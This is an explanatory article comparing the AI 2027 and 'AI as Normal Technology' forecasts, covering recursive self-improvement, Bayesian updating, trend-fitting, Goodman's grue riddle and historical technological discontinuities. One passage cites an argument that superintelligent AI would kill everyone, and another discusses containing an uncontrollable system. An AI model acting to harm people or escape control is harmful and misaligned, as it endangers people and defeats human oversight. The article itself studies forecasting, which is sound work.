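# Short-term tests of whether AI will break with the pattern of earlier technologies

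## The two forecasts and what separates them

Forecasters disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will change the world much faster than any earlier technology did. Those who hold the discontinuity view expect that it will, usually after AI takes over the research that improves AI. Those who hold the continuity view expect AI to develop and spread over decades without a break in the pace of change, as electricity and the internet did. The two groups expect very different worlds in 2040, but they have mostly agreed about the next year or two, which makes it hard to learn early which of them is right.

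The best-known statements of both views came out in April 2025. *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project, is a scenario with specific dates by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and two co-authors, in which AI surpasses people at everything within a few years. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, sets out the rival forecast and was published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. That July, Larsen and Kapoor spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and found none. Both teams later signed a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk. They all thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Strong AGI here means AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, at least as well as they do it, and faster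 and more cheaply.

### Research that speeds up research

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the reasoning behind the discontinuity view to the mathematician I. J. Good, who observed in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities could therefore design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This process is now called recursive self-improvement. AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Lifland describes the same process in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026).

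*AI 2027* measures the loop with a "progress multiplier". Its fictional company, OpenBrain, trains its models mainly to help with AI research. A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without. The figure accounts for the time that experiments take to run but excludes the gains from adding more computing power. Those gains supply about half of all AI progress, so a multiplier of 1.5 speeds up overall progress by only about a quarter. In the scenario, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and reaches 3 in January 2027.

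"AI 2027" mostly extends straight trend lines for computing power, algorithms and test scores through 2025 and 2026. From 2027, it has AI speeding up AI research, so progress rises above those lines. Within that year, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at all tasks. The forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year for this, though their median dates were later.

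However much AI speeds up research, progress lasts only until there are no more improvements to find. In the paper's example, ordinary research halves the cost of training a given model every year, and AI then multiplies the pace by 100, so the cost halves every 3.65 days. If five to ten years' worth of ordinary progress remained, AI would use it up in 18 to 37 days. The size of the break therefore depends on how much improvement is still possible as well as on how fast AI achieves it.

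All this could happen with little visible change elsewhere, because factory construction and regulation hardly affect research that runs on a company's own computers. Scott Alexander, another of the scenario's authors, describes the midpoint of the process in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* as "a data center full of superintelligences in a world which is otherwise unchanged".

### Bottlenecks outside the machine

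Narayanan and Kapoor start instead with the people who have to use the technology. They divide its progress into four stages. Invention produces new methods, innovation turns the methods into products, adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives large language models as an example of an invention, an AI code editor as a product built on them, and people who make simple apps with the editor as early adopters. Each stage has its own speed limit, and faster invention does not lift the limits on the other three.

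Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little by simply switching to electric power. The gains came after they redesigned whole factories around the production line and reorganised work, hiring and training to match.

The later stages also slow the earlier ones, because developers learn from use. After a few hours of playing against itself, the program AlphaZero could beat any human at chess. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of trial and correction, but this took over two decades because developers could not safely scale up trials on public roads as quickly. Much of what organisations know is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the learning sector by sector. And when a machine takes over a task, the task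 becomes cheap and people move to work that machines cannot yet do. For these reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect a large part of the economy to be automated all at once.

The essay's forecast is partly a recommendation. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an independent analysis of the essay, reduces it to a prediction that there is no fast path to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and a choice people will make to keep humans in the loop. A slow outcome could therefore come from deliberate restraint as easily as from limits in the technology.

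The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI 2027 team's reply, argues that the boldest adopters set the pace of change and that the most important ones are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already use their newest models. The slow development of self-driving cars may show only that current AI needs too much data. Human teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and better AI might also need less data.

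Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that their case does not depend on whether AI can improve itself, because an AI system cannot remove outside obstacles by improving its own design. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. The AI 2027 team thinks that superintelligent AI could help clear the outside obstacles, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. The two forecasts can therefore both hold for a while, with very fast progress in the laboratory and slow change outside it. They differ on what happens when the AI systems developed in the laboratory meet the obstacles outside it.

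### Three meanings of "discontinuity"

The word "discontinuity" covers three different claims, and the two camps do not line up neatly for or against all of them.

One kind of discontinuity is a jump off a trend line, where a measure of AI ability lands far above the level that earlier points would have predicted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", defended a forecast of abrupt change in debates with Robin Hanson in 2008 and Paul Christiano in 2021. AI 2027 forecasts no such jump. The AI 2027 reply says "There are no discontinuities in our model" and compares the curve to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual at every millimetre but still steep. Narayanan and Kapoor think sudden improvements in AI methods are "certainly possible" and deny only that sudden economic effects would follow.

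A second meaning of discontinuity is steady acceleration through feedback. Progress has no sudden jumps, but the curve keeps getting steeper because better AI shortens the wait for the next improvement. AI 2027 forecasts this kind of acceleration, which is the most common current form of the discontinuity view. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to take a gradually larger part in AI research, but they disagree with AI 2027 about how steep a smooth curve can get.

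A break can also mean a change in the kind of effect AI has. In their joint statement, both sides describe AI before strong AGI as a normal technology. It takes over some tasks, the people who did them move to others, and some remaining step holds back the whole process. Strong AGI would be better than people at those other tasks too. Both sides agree that if it arrived within a decade, things would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can build it in a laboratory, without extended feedback from the real world.

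A smooth climb can end in a change of this third sort. Suppose that a research project is a series of steps, and that AI cuts the time for 90% of the work to nothing. People still do the other 10%, so the project runs ten times as fast. At 99% it runs a hundred times as fast, and at 100% no human step slows it down, though the wait for experiments may. The last few percent therefore matter a great deal, and forecasters treat them differently. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the research group METR, assumes that AI approaches full automation of AI research but never reaches it. METR contrasts this with the AI Futures Project's model, in which AI reaches full automation of coding.

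Narayanan argues that people would still have essential work to do even at 100%. He notes that many software teams already have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and ship products only moderately faster. He expects AI to take over every task that people can specify, while humans keep the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. His examples come from software, where the evidence is recent and he acknowledges that the effect on users is unclear.

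### When it arrives and how fast it goes

A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI, and its speed is a separate forecast. AI 2027 allots about a year to takeoff in its scenario and considers a pace up to five times faster or slower plausible, a range from ten weeks to five years. A forecaster who expects strong AGI in 2045 with a very fast takeoff expects a sharper break than one who expects it in 2028 with a slow takeoff, despite having a longer timeline.

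AI timelines change often. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. The following spring, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid 2028. Neither change alone shows how quickly far stronger AI would follow. But the date of full automation and the speed of later progress have causes in common. The December delay came largely from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding.

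If AI passes a hard test two years ahead of schedule, that isn't necessarily evidence of a break, since the trend may always have been steeper than people thought. Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that AI's effects will be slow, which allows for rapid gains in ability. They therefore tell readers not to move towards their view because a new model disappoints, or away from it because a company announces a breakthrough. But they accept in the joint statement that strong AGI within the decade would mean their framework had failed.

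Some evidence bears on both quantities. METR estimated in November 2026 that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpret this as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, and now forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. A measured acceleration caused by AI is direct evidence about the feedback loop, unlike a high test score. But METR's range ran from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR found most useful, as Salvaggio points out, so outsiders cannot check the central figure.

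That same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, repeated that human and organisational change, more than AI's abilities, will set the pace of change in society. In July, Narayanan (2026) had already written in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework was correct and useful "unless and until" a discontinuity comes, for example through recursive self-improvement. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The old agreement about the near future has therefore weakened on the subject of the AI companies' own research.

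### How far a piece of evidence should move a forecast

Somebody waits at a bus stop and wonders whether the company has cancelled the route. She thinks there is one chance in five that it has, which makes the odds 1 to 4. Ten minutes after the scheduled time, no bus has come. If the company has cancelled the route, this was certain. If the bus still runs, a delay that long happens one time in four. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second:

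1 ÷ 0.25 = 4

Under Bayesian updating, she should multiply her old odds by this ratio. Odds of 1 to 4 become 4 to 4, so she should now think cancellation is as likely as not. A likelihood ratio of two to one is one bit of evidence, four to one is two bits, and eight to one is three.

Much of the news about AI is equally likely under both forecasts, so its likelihood ratio is one and it provides zero bits of evidence for either. In 2025, both camps expected AI to master most existing tests within a few years. When it does, each side can claim a correct prediction, but the odds between the two forecasts won't change.

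A surprising event favours one forecast only if it was less likely under the other. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had barely changed. Even in Kokotajlo's version of its model, the most aggressive, a speed-up as large as the one that Lifland and colleagues inferred in November had less than a 4% chance. Calculating a likelihood ratio also requires the probability of that speed-up under the continuity view. If that probability was 1%, the ratio could be nearly four to one in favour of the discontinuity view, and if it was 4% or more, the speed-up would not favour the discontinuity view at all. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had not tried to quantify probabilities, so there is no figure for the continuity view.

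### What a late answer would cost

Governments have to choose policies before they know which forecast is right, and some policies that would help in one future would do harm in the other. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands through export controls, licences and bans on openly released models. These measures might help contain a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, they concentrate the market and leave many products with the weaknesses of the same few models. Open release prevents that concentration and spreads the means of defence, but it could make an uncontrollable system impossible to recall.

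Lifland and colleagues now call for the industry to pause or substantially slow frontier development, followed by an international agreement. If they are right about 2027, a government that waits for unmistakable economic signs may have only months to act. But a long pause would delay AI's benefits if they are wrong, and on the continuity view those benefits already take hard work to obtain.

A few measures make sense under either forecast, and the two camps jointly endorse several, including independent audits, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. For other measures, Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to proceed cautiously with policies suited to normal technology and be ready to change course. How well this works depends on how reliably governments can detect that a change is needed. In Asterisk, both camps asked for measurements that could distinguish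 the two futures before either arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor had written a few months earlier that evidence was unlikely to resolve the differences in worldview.

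## Why opposed forecasts can agree about the next few years

Two forecasters can disagree completely about 2040 and still make the same predictions for the next three years. Suppose Dana, who holds the discontinuity view, expects ordinary progress until AI can do its own research and then an enormous acceleration, while Colin, who holds the continuity view, expects ordinary progress throughout. Until AI reaches Dana's threshold, they both predict by extending the same trend lines. Yudkowsky gave roughly this explanation in 2021 for why his predictions overlapped with Christiano's.

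If Dana and Colin give every event before the threshold the same probability, every likelihood ratio is one, and so is the combined ratio found by multiplying them. Dana could make a hundred correct predictions in a row without becoming any more likely to be right about 2040, because Colin would have made the same predictions.

Forecasters who agree in words may still give slightly different probabilities. Suppose Dana and Colin both call ten unrelated events likely, but Dana gives each a 90% chance and Colin gives each 80%. Each event that happens favours Dana by 90 to 80, or 1.125, and each one that fails to happen favours Colin by two to one. If nine of the ten happen, as Dana expects, the combined ratio is 1.125⁹ × 0.5, or about 1.44 in Dana's favour, which is about half a bit of evidence from all ten questions.

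### Waiting for a sudden break

Suppose Dana thinks that a sudden break has a 10% chance of coming in any given year, starting now, while Colin thinks it will never come. Colin was certain that the first year would be quiet, and Dana gave that a 90% chance. After three quiet years the likelihood ratio is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

Someone who started with even odds between the two views should now give Dana's a probability of about 42%. One bit of evidence against her takes between six and seven quiet years to accumulate. A break would be far more informative. It would refute Colin outright, and even if he had allowed a 1% chance each year, it would favour Dana by ten to one. But that evidence would come too late to give people the warning they wanted.

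Now suppose Dana expects AI to break with the pattern only after it has automated AI research, which has not happened yet. She is then as sure as Colin that the years before that will pass without a break, so three such years, or even thirty, would give no evidence about which of them is right.

Many people hold a mixture of these views. Someone might split the discontinuity view equally between a version in which a break could come in any year and one in which it must wait for the threshold. Under this mixture, three quiet years have a probability of about 86%, so they would lower an observer's confidence in the discontinuity view only from 50% to 46%. Within that view, the threshold version's share would rise from 50% to 58%. A long quiet spell therefore moves people who still hold the discontinuity view towards the threshold version, which quiet years cannot test.

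### Steady growth and accelerating growth

AI 2027 forecasts a curve that keeps getting steeper, and such a curve can pass for ordinary growth for a long time. Two formulas illustrate this. Both describe the level of some measure of AI after t years, and both start at 1:

steady growth: e^(0.05t)

accelerating growth: 20 ÷ (20 − t)

The steady curve always grows at 5% a year. The accelerating curve also starts at 5%, but its growth rate is 1 ÷ (20 − t), which reaches 10% in year 10 and 100% in year 19. In this pattern, called hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises in proportion to the level. The curve goes to infinity in year 20, but forecasters expect such a model to stop matching reality before then, as the philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that recursive self-improvement could produce hyperbolic growth,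 but calls it a strong assumption that such growth would be sustained.

| Year | Accelerating | Steady | Likelihood ratio, 10% errors | Likelihood ratio, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.33 | 1.28 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 1.82 | 1.57 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.65 | 64 | 1.6 |
| 13 | 2.86 | 1.92 | over a million | 9.5 |
| 15 | 4.00 | 2.12 | over a million | about 370 |
| 19 | 20 | 2.59 | over a million | over a million |

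The last two columns give the evidence for acceleration, assuming one reading a year, with every reading on the accelerating curve. With 10% errors, about two readings in three fall within 10% of the true level. For each year, the calculation takes the gap between the logarithms of the two curves, divides it by the error, squares the result and halves it. The likelihood ratio is e raised to the sum of the yearly results.

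After five years the two curves are almost impossible to tell apart. The evidence for one over the other reaches ten to one in year 9 if the errors are 10%, and in about year 13 if they are 30%.

Even these figures overstate how easily an observer could tell the forecasts apart, because Colin had to commit to 5% growth in advance. If he can instead choose the steady rate that best fits the first ten readings, he will choose 6.4% and say that AI was always growing a little faster than he had thought. With 10% errors, the ratio then falls from 64 to about 1.5, and the evidence against him doesn't reach ten to one again until year 13.

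Real measurements of AI have the same problem. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an AI system completes half of the time. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis from early 2026, fits four kinds of curve to METR's results and finds that all four fit about equally well. The exponential curve reaches a time horizon of 125 years in mid 2032, on average. One of the faster-than-exponential curves reaches it in late 2029, and a curve that levels off almost never does. The reanalysis also tried a curve that goes to infinity on a particular date. The data barely changed the initial estimate of that date, because the likelihood ratio between different dates was close to one.

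METR (2026) similarly says that the AI Futures Project's timelines depend heavily on exactly how much faster than exponentially the time horizon will grow, and that there is little data about this. In March 2026, METR also described the confidence intervals on its own time horizon measurements as very wide.

Better data would help only up to a point. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) imagine an observer who sees each improvement to AI as it arrives, knows how often improvements came at the start, and knows exactly how strong any acceleration would be. If each improvement doubles AI's ability and, under acceleration, improvements then come at a 31% higher rate, the observer has to see nine of them to keep the chance of a wrong verdict below 5%. By then AI's ability has grown 512-fold. If the observer doesn't know how strong the acceleration might be, no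 fixed number of observations is enough, because a weak enough acceleration will always look like steady progress.

Ord argues more generally that whether growth would reach infinity in a finite time depends on how fast AI improves at every level of ability, including levels that nobody has reached. Faster improvement at one level can offset slower improvement at another. Without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, measurements over a finite range can neither confirm such an explosion nor rule one out. Some curves also fall between the two in the table. If AI's ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, it would eventually outgrow every exponential but would not reach infinity in a finite time.

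### Growth that levels off

Growth may also slow down, and this is just as hard to see early. An S-curve starts out almost exactly like an exponential and then bends towards a ceiling. In the standard version, the logistic curve, the level equals the exponential divided by one plus the exponential's share of the ceiling. When the exponential reaches a tenth of the ceiling, the S-curve is at

1 ÷ 1.1 = 0.909

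of the exponential's level, or about 9% below it. Readings with 30% errors would hardly reveal this. Yet the exponential is only 3.3 doublings away from the ceiling. If it doubles every seven months, it gets there in under two years, and by then the S-curve is at half its level.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models. The curve's inflection point, where growth in absolute terms starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at that point, so the fit implied that time horizons would never exceed twice their June 2025 level. METR's later estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate gives no sign of such a plateau. But Ge and colleagues fitted the curve to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not to make a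 firm forecast of their own, and they wrote that "it is impossible to rule out either alternative from data alone".

They also explain how a run of S-curves can look like a single exponential. In their model, the underlying language models improved quickly and then slowed down. Training in step-by-step reasoning then brought a second wave of improvement, which multiplied the gains from the first. Overall growth stays roughly exponential as long as new waves keep coming, but no one can tell from past data whether there will be another.

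An eventual ceiling doesn't settle the dispute between Dana and Colin either, because they disagree about how high the ceiling is and how fast AI approaches it. Dana can accept the path Ord thinks plausible, in which AI research accelerates as machines replace people, settles into a much faster exponential and only then levels off.

### Goodman's riddle

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to state this problem long before anyone applied it to AI, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) gives the details. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, say the start of 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then.

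An object is grue if it is green and first examined by the end of 2030, or blue and first examined later. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if all emeralds are grue, those first examined after 2030 will be blue. Goodman called this the new riddle of induction. Something other than the observations must explain why it is reasonable to expect green emeralds after 2030.

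Dana's forecast has the same form as the grue hypothesis. She expects AI to behave like a normal technology before a threshold and differently afterwards, so all the evidence from before the threshold fits both her view and Colin's.

Whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on which words a language starts with. To an English speaker "green" seems simpler, because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed a similar test, that only words that refer to no particular time or place are suitable for predictions. But let "bleen" be the opposite of "grue", so that a thing is bleen if someone examines it before 2030 and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. Someone who grew up speaking only of grue and bleen would need a date to define "green", as grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise.

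The shape of a trend in AI also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings. But Elo is logarithmic, so, as Ord notes, the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Anyone who wants to extend the simplest line must first choose a scale. Simplicity doesn't clearly favour steady growth over acceleration either. In the formulas that economists use, the same equation produces both, depending on the exponent. Steady exponential growth requires an exponent of exactly one, and any higher exponent gives accelerating, hyperbolic growth.

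Goodman thought that predictions should use words that people have already used in many successful predictions, such as "green", rather than words hardly ever used that way, such as "grue". He called the well-used words entrenched. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that this solution is inadequate. It is also hard to apply to technology, because which pattern is entrenched depends on how far back the record goes. Steady growth is the familiar pattern of recent generations, but the economist Michael Kremer found that over the last million years, population's percentage growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which is the hyperbolic pattern.

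Forecasts based on long records can also be wrong. Li and colleagues recall that in 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. A month before that date, it was clear that the population would not follow it.

The most useful reply for forecasters is to ask about causes. Emeralds are green because of their chemical composition, which doesn't depend on when a jeweller first looks at one. A botanist who examines maple leaves only in summer finds them all green, but she expects them to turn red because she knows that leaves change colour in autumn. *Goodman's Paradox* uses imaginary cases like this, in which background knowledge makes it reasonable to project "grue" and unreasonable to project "green".

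A forecast of change at a threshold is therefore worth taking seriously if someone can explain what would cause the change. Dana argues that AI research has always depended on a limited number of human researchers, and that automation would remove this limit. Colin answers that the need for experiments and real-world feedback would still slow the research down. Their past predictions can't settle this disagreement, though evidence about what limits AI research might.

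### Auxiliary assumptions

A broad view of the future predicts particular events only when combined with further assumptions, which philosophers of science call auxiliary assumptions. Dana believes that automated research will bring explosive progress, but this implies nothing about 2027 until she adds a date for the automation. If 2027 passes without such progress, she can keep the belief and move the date. Colin believes that AI will change society slowly, which implies nothing about next year's test scores unless he also assumes something about how closely social change follows AI's abilities. If the scores rise sharply, he can drop that assumption and keep his belief.

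Revisions of this kind can be sound. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and dropped the assumption that they knew of every planet. They calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 they found Neptune there. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, so they proposed another planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained Mercury's path. Astronomers could test both revisions because each told them where to look for a planet. If Dana moves her date, she can meet the same standard by naming something that people should observe before the new date and that Colin does not expect.

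A forecaster who spreads probability over many outcomes gets less support from the result than one who correctly favoured it. Suppose next year has ten possible outcomes. Colin gives each 10%, while Dana gives one 60% and divides the rest equally among the other nine. If Dana's favourite occurs, the evidence favours her forecast over Colin's by six to one. If any other outcome occurs, it favours Colin's by 2.25 to one. A forecaster who gives no probabilities can't be marked down in this way, since almost any result can seem to fit the view once it is known.

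### Forecasts that nobody can test yet

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that it must rule out some possible observation. A forecast that is compatible with any outcome before its threshold is reached seems to fail this test, and some critics conclude that it deserves no weight.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this kind of objection to Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, whose book argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They write that a theory of how AI learns is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares have responded to each new piece of contrary evidence by insisting that their theory had always been compatible with it. Their objection concerns AI's motives rather than the speed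 of progress, but it also applies to Dana if she predicts nothing distinctive before her threshold.

The objection is partly right. Dana cannot count ordinary progress as a success for her view, even if she predicted it accurately. She also risks less than Colin does. A sudden break tomorrow would refute him, but years of ordinary progress cannot refute her because her threshold has no date. Still, ordinary progress does not count in Colin's favor either, because Dana also expected it. His claim that progress would stay ordinary after the automation of AI research is as untested as her claim that it would not, so if the lack of tests were a reason to give her claim no weight, it would also be a reason to give his none.

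People can also test the mechanism behind a forecast before the predicted event happens. Suppose one engineer thinks a bridge will carry cars for years and then collapse under its first 60-tonne lorry, while her colleague thinks the bridge is sound. Every car that crosses safely fits both forecasts. Before any such lorry arrives, they can cut a sample of the steel, measure its strength and calculate the load the bridge can bear.

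For AI, one such measurement is the return to research effort. Li and colleagues use a ratio, r, that compares how much extra progress comes from more research labour with how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In their model, fully automated research leads to an explosion if and only if r is above one. They cite an estimate with a 90% interval from 0.727 to 2.094, and the probability distribution they chose to match it gives r a 74% chance of being above one. Somebody who began with even odds could learn a little from this, but r could still plausibly be above or below one.

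Ord proposes measuring the "generation time", which is how long AI takes to build a better successor, and suggests that governments could require AI companies to report it. He shows mathematically that growth can approach infinity only if the generation time shrinks quickly towards zero. He thinks it probably can't, because each kind of improvement is likely to need some minimum time. But a minimum wouldn't prove Colin right. Ord points out that research running at a constant ten times its old speed would still bring a decade of progress every year.

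These measurements of returns to AI research at today's level are only limited evidence about returns at much higher levels. The steel sample mostly avoids this problem because an engineer knows how the strength of a small piece relates to the strength of a beam. The measurements are still better evidence than another year in which both forecasters were right.

### Lead time

A test can give the right answer too late to be useful. In Li and colleagues' model, an observer needs to see nine doublings to reach a verdict, and by then only about 9% of the expected time before the explosion remains. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months on average, the whole process takes about 19 months, and the observer has about seven weeks left. These numbers illustrate the model and are not a forecast of AI development. A response that takes a year to prepare must begin while the expected doubling time is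 at least 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of being ready, so with an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, even starting on the first day would be too late to have that chance.

Progress in smaller steps would give more warning. If each improvement raised AI's ability by 1% instead of doubling it, the approximate formula implies that the observer would need about 130 improvements. By then, AI's ability would have grown less than fourfold, and about 60% of the expected time would remain.

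Observers have been slow to confirm even a modest change of pace. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report suggested, based on only six data points, that progress had sped up in 2024. METR confirmed the faster trend in its 2026 update.

Observers can get an answer sooner if they accept more false alarms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests of AI into one scale of ability and uses simulated data to measure how quickly a sudden doubling in the rate of progress could be detected. With moderate noise, the method detected the change within two to three months, but it also raised an alarm in an average of 38% of simulations with no acceleration. Even if it caught every real acceleration, an alarm would be only about 2.6 times (1 ÷ 0.38) as likely with an acceleration as without one. A gradual acceleration would be harder to detect than the sudden one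 simulated.

How much warning a government gets therefore depends partly on how much evidence it demands. Suppose an official gives the accelerating curve in the table a 5% chance and takes yearly readings with 30% errors. To be 95% sure of the acceleration before acting, she needs a likelihood ratio of 361, which she gets in year 15, five years before the curve goes to infinity. But if missing a real acceleration would do nine times as much harm as responding to a false one, she should act once the probability reaches 10%. That takes a ratio of only 2.1, which she has by year 11, with nine years left.

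## How earlier technologies behaved before a sudden advance

A forecast of sudden change needs less evidence if earlier technologies often changed suddenly. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), by the research project AI Impacts, looks for sudden jumps in 38 historical trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Its main authors are Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027.

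### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced suddenly, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Some came from friends and questions posted online, and others from a public offer of rewards, which Discover reported as $50 to $500 for each strong example. The researchers then looked for relevant measures with usable historical data, and set many suggestions aside because they found none.

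They expressed the size of a jump as the number of years by which progress came early. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. At the old rate the extra 200 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is

200 ÷ 2 − 5 = 95 years

AI Impacts called a jump large if it was more than 100 years, and robust if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation. Of the 38 trends, 20 had a jump of at least ten years, 15 had a large one, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all the large, robust jumps.

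| Event | Date | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | late 1850s | size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | altitude reached | 227 |
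| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | length of span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | energy per kilogram of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Several famous inventions don't count as sudden advances. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Chess programs improved so steadily that a 2008 data point four years ahead of the trend stands out.

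The size of a jump also depends on the curve that researchers draw through the earlier points. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any previous ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) points out that the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing along a curve more like a hyperbola. If ships in general were following that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. The hyperbola went to infinity in the late 1860s, but it took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the Great Eastern.

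Someone watching the right trends could have seen some of the jumps coming. Aeroplane speeds rose gradually, but no plane could set an Atlantic record until it could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The Wright brothers' first plane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, close to the record for ocean liners in 1909. By 1919, planes had improved so much that the first to cross non-stop was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Grace thinks an observer could have predicted the missile's jump in the same way, because a ballistic missile has to travel at thousands of knots to cross an ocean at all.

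### Explosives in 1940

Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, kilogram for kilogram, to twice as powerful. That is two doublings, or one every 500 years. In August 1940, five years before the atomic bombs fell on Japan, someone extending this trend would have predicted that the best explosive of 1945 would be

2 × 2^(5/500) = 2.01

times as powerful as TNT. The Nagasaki bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful. That is 11 more doublings, which would have taken about 5,600 years at the old rate. AI Impacts gets about 7,000 years from its own data, and more than 3,000 under other assumptions about the earlier trend.

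Physics gave a much better forecast than the trend did. *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940) estimated that a uranium bomb would release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite. Even if the weapon weighed five tons, it would release 200 times as much energy per kilogram as dynamite. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* calls the estimate very conservative in hindsight. *How Have Nuclear Weapons Evolved Since Oppenheimer and the Trinity Test?* (Park, 2023) puts the two bombs used in the war at about 15,000 and 21,000 tons of TNT. The physicists' estimate of the energy released was therefore too low by a factor of about 15 to 20, while the trend's figure for energy per kilogram was too low by a factor of more than 2,000.

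Frisch and Peierls also named the weakest point in their argument, which was that they were unsure how much uranium a bomb needed. They wrote that experiments on a small separated sample would settle the question. Their estimate of the time needed was less reliable. They thought separating enough uranium would take several months in the most favourable circumstances, but the Manhattan Project took about three years to develop a bomb.

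Physicists mostly began to think nuclear weapons plausible in about 1939, so an observer in 1935 could not have made the forecast from physics. Frisch and Peierls urged secrecy in case a rumour gave German scientists the idea, and most observers in 1940 did not know that anyone had made the forecast.

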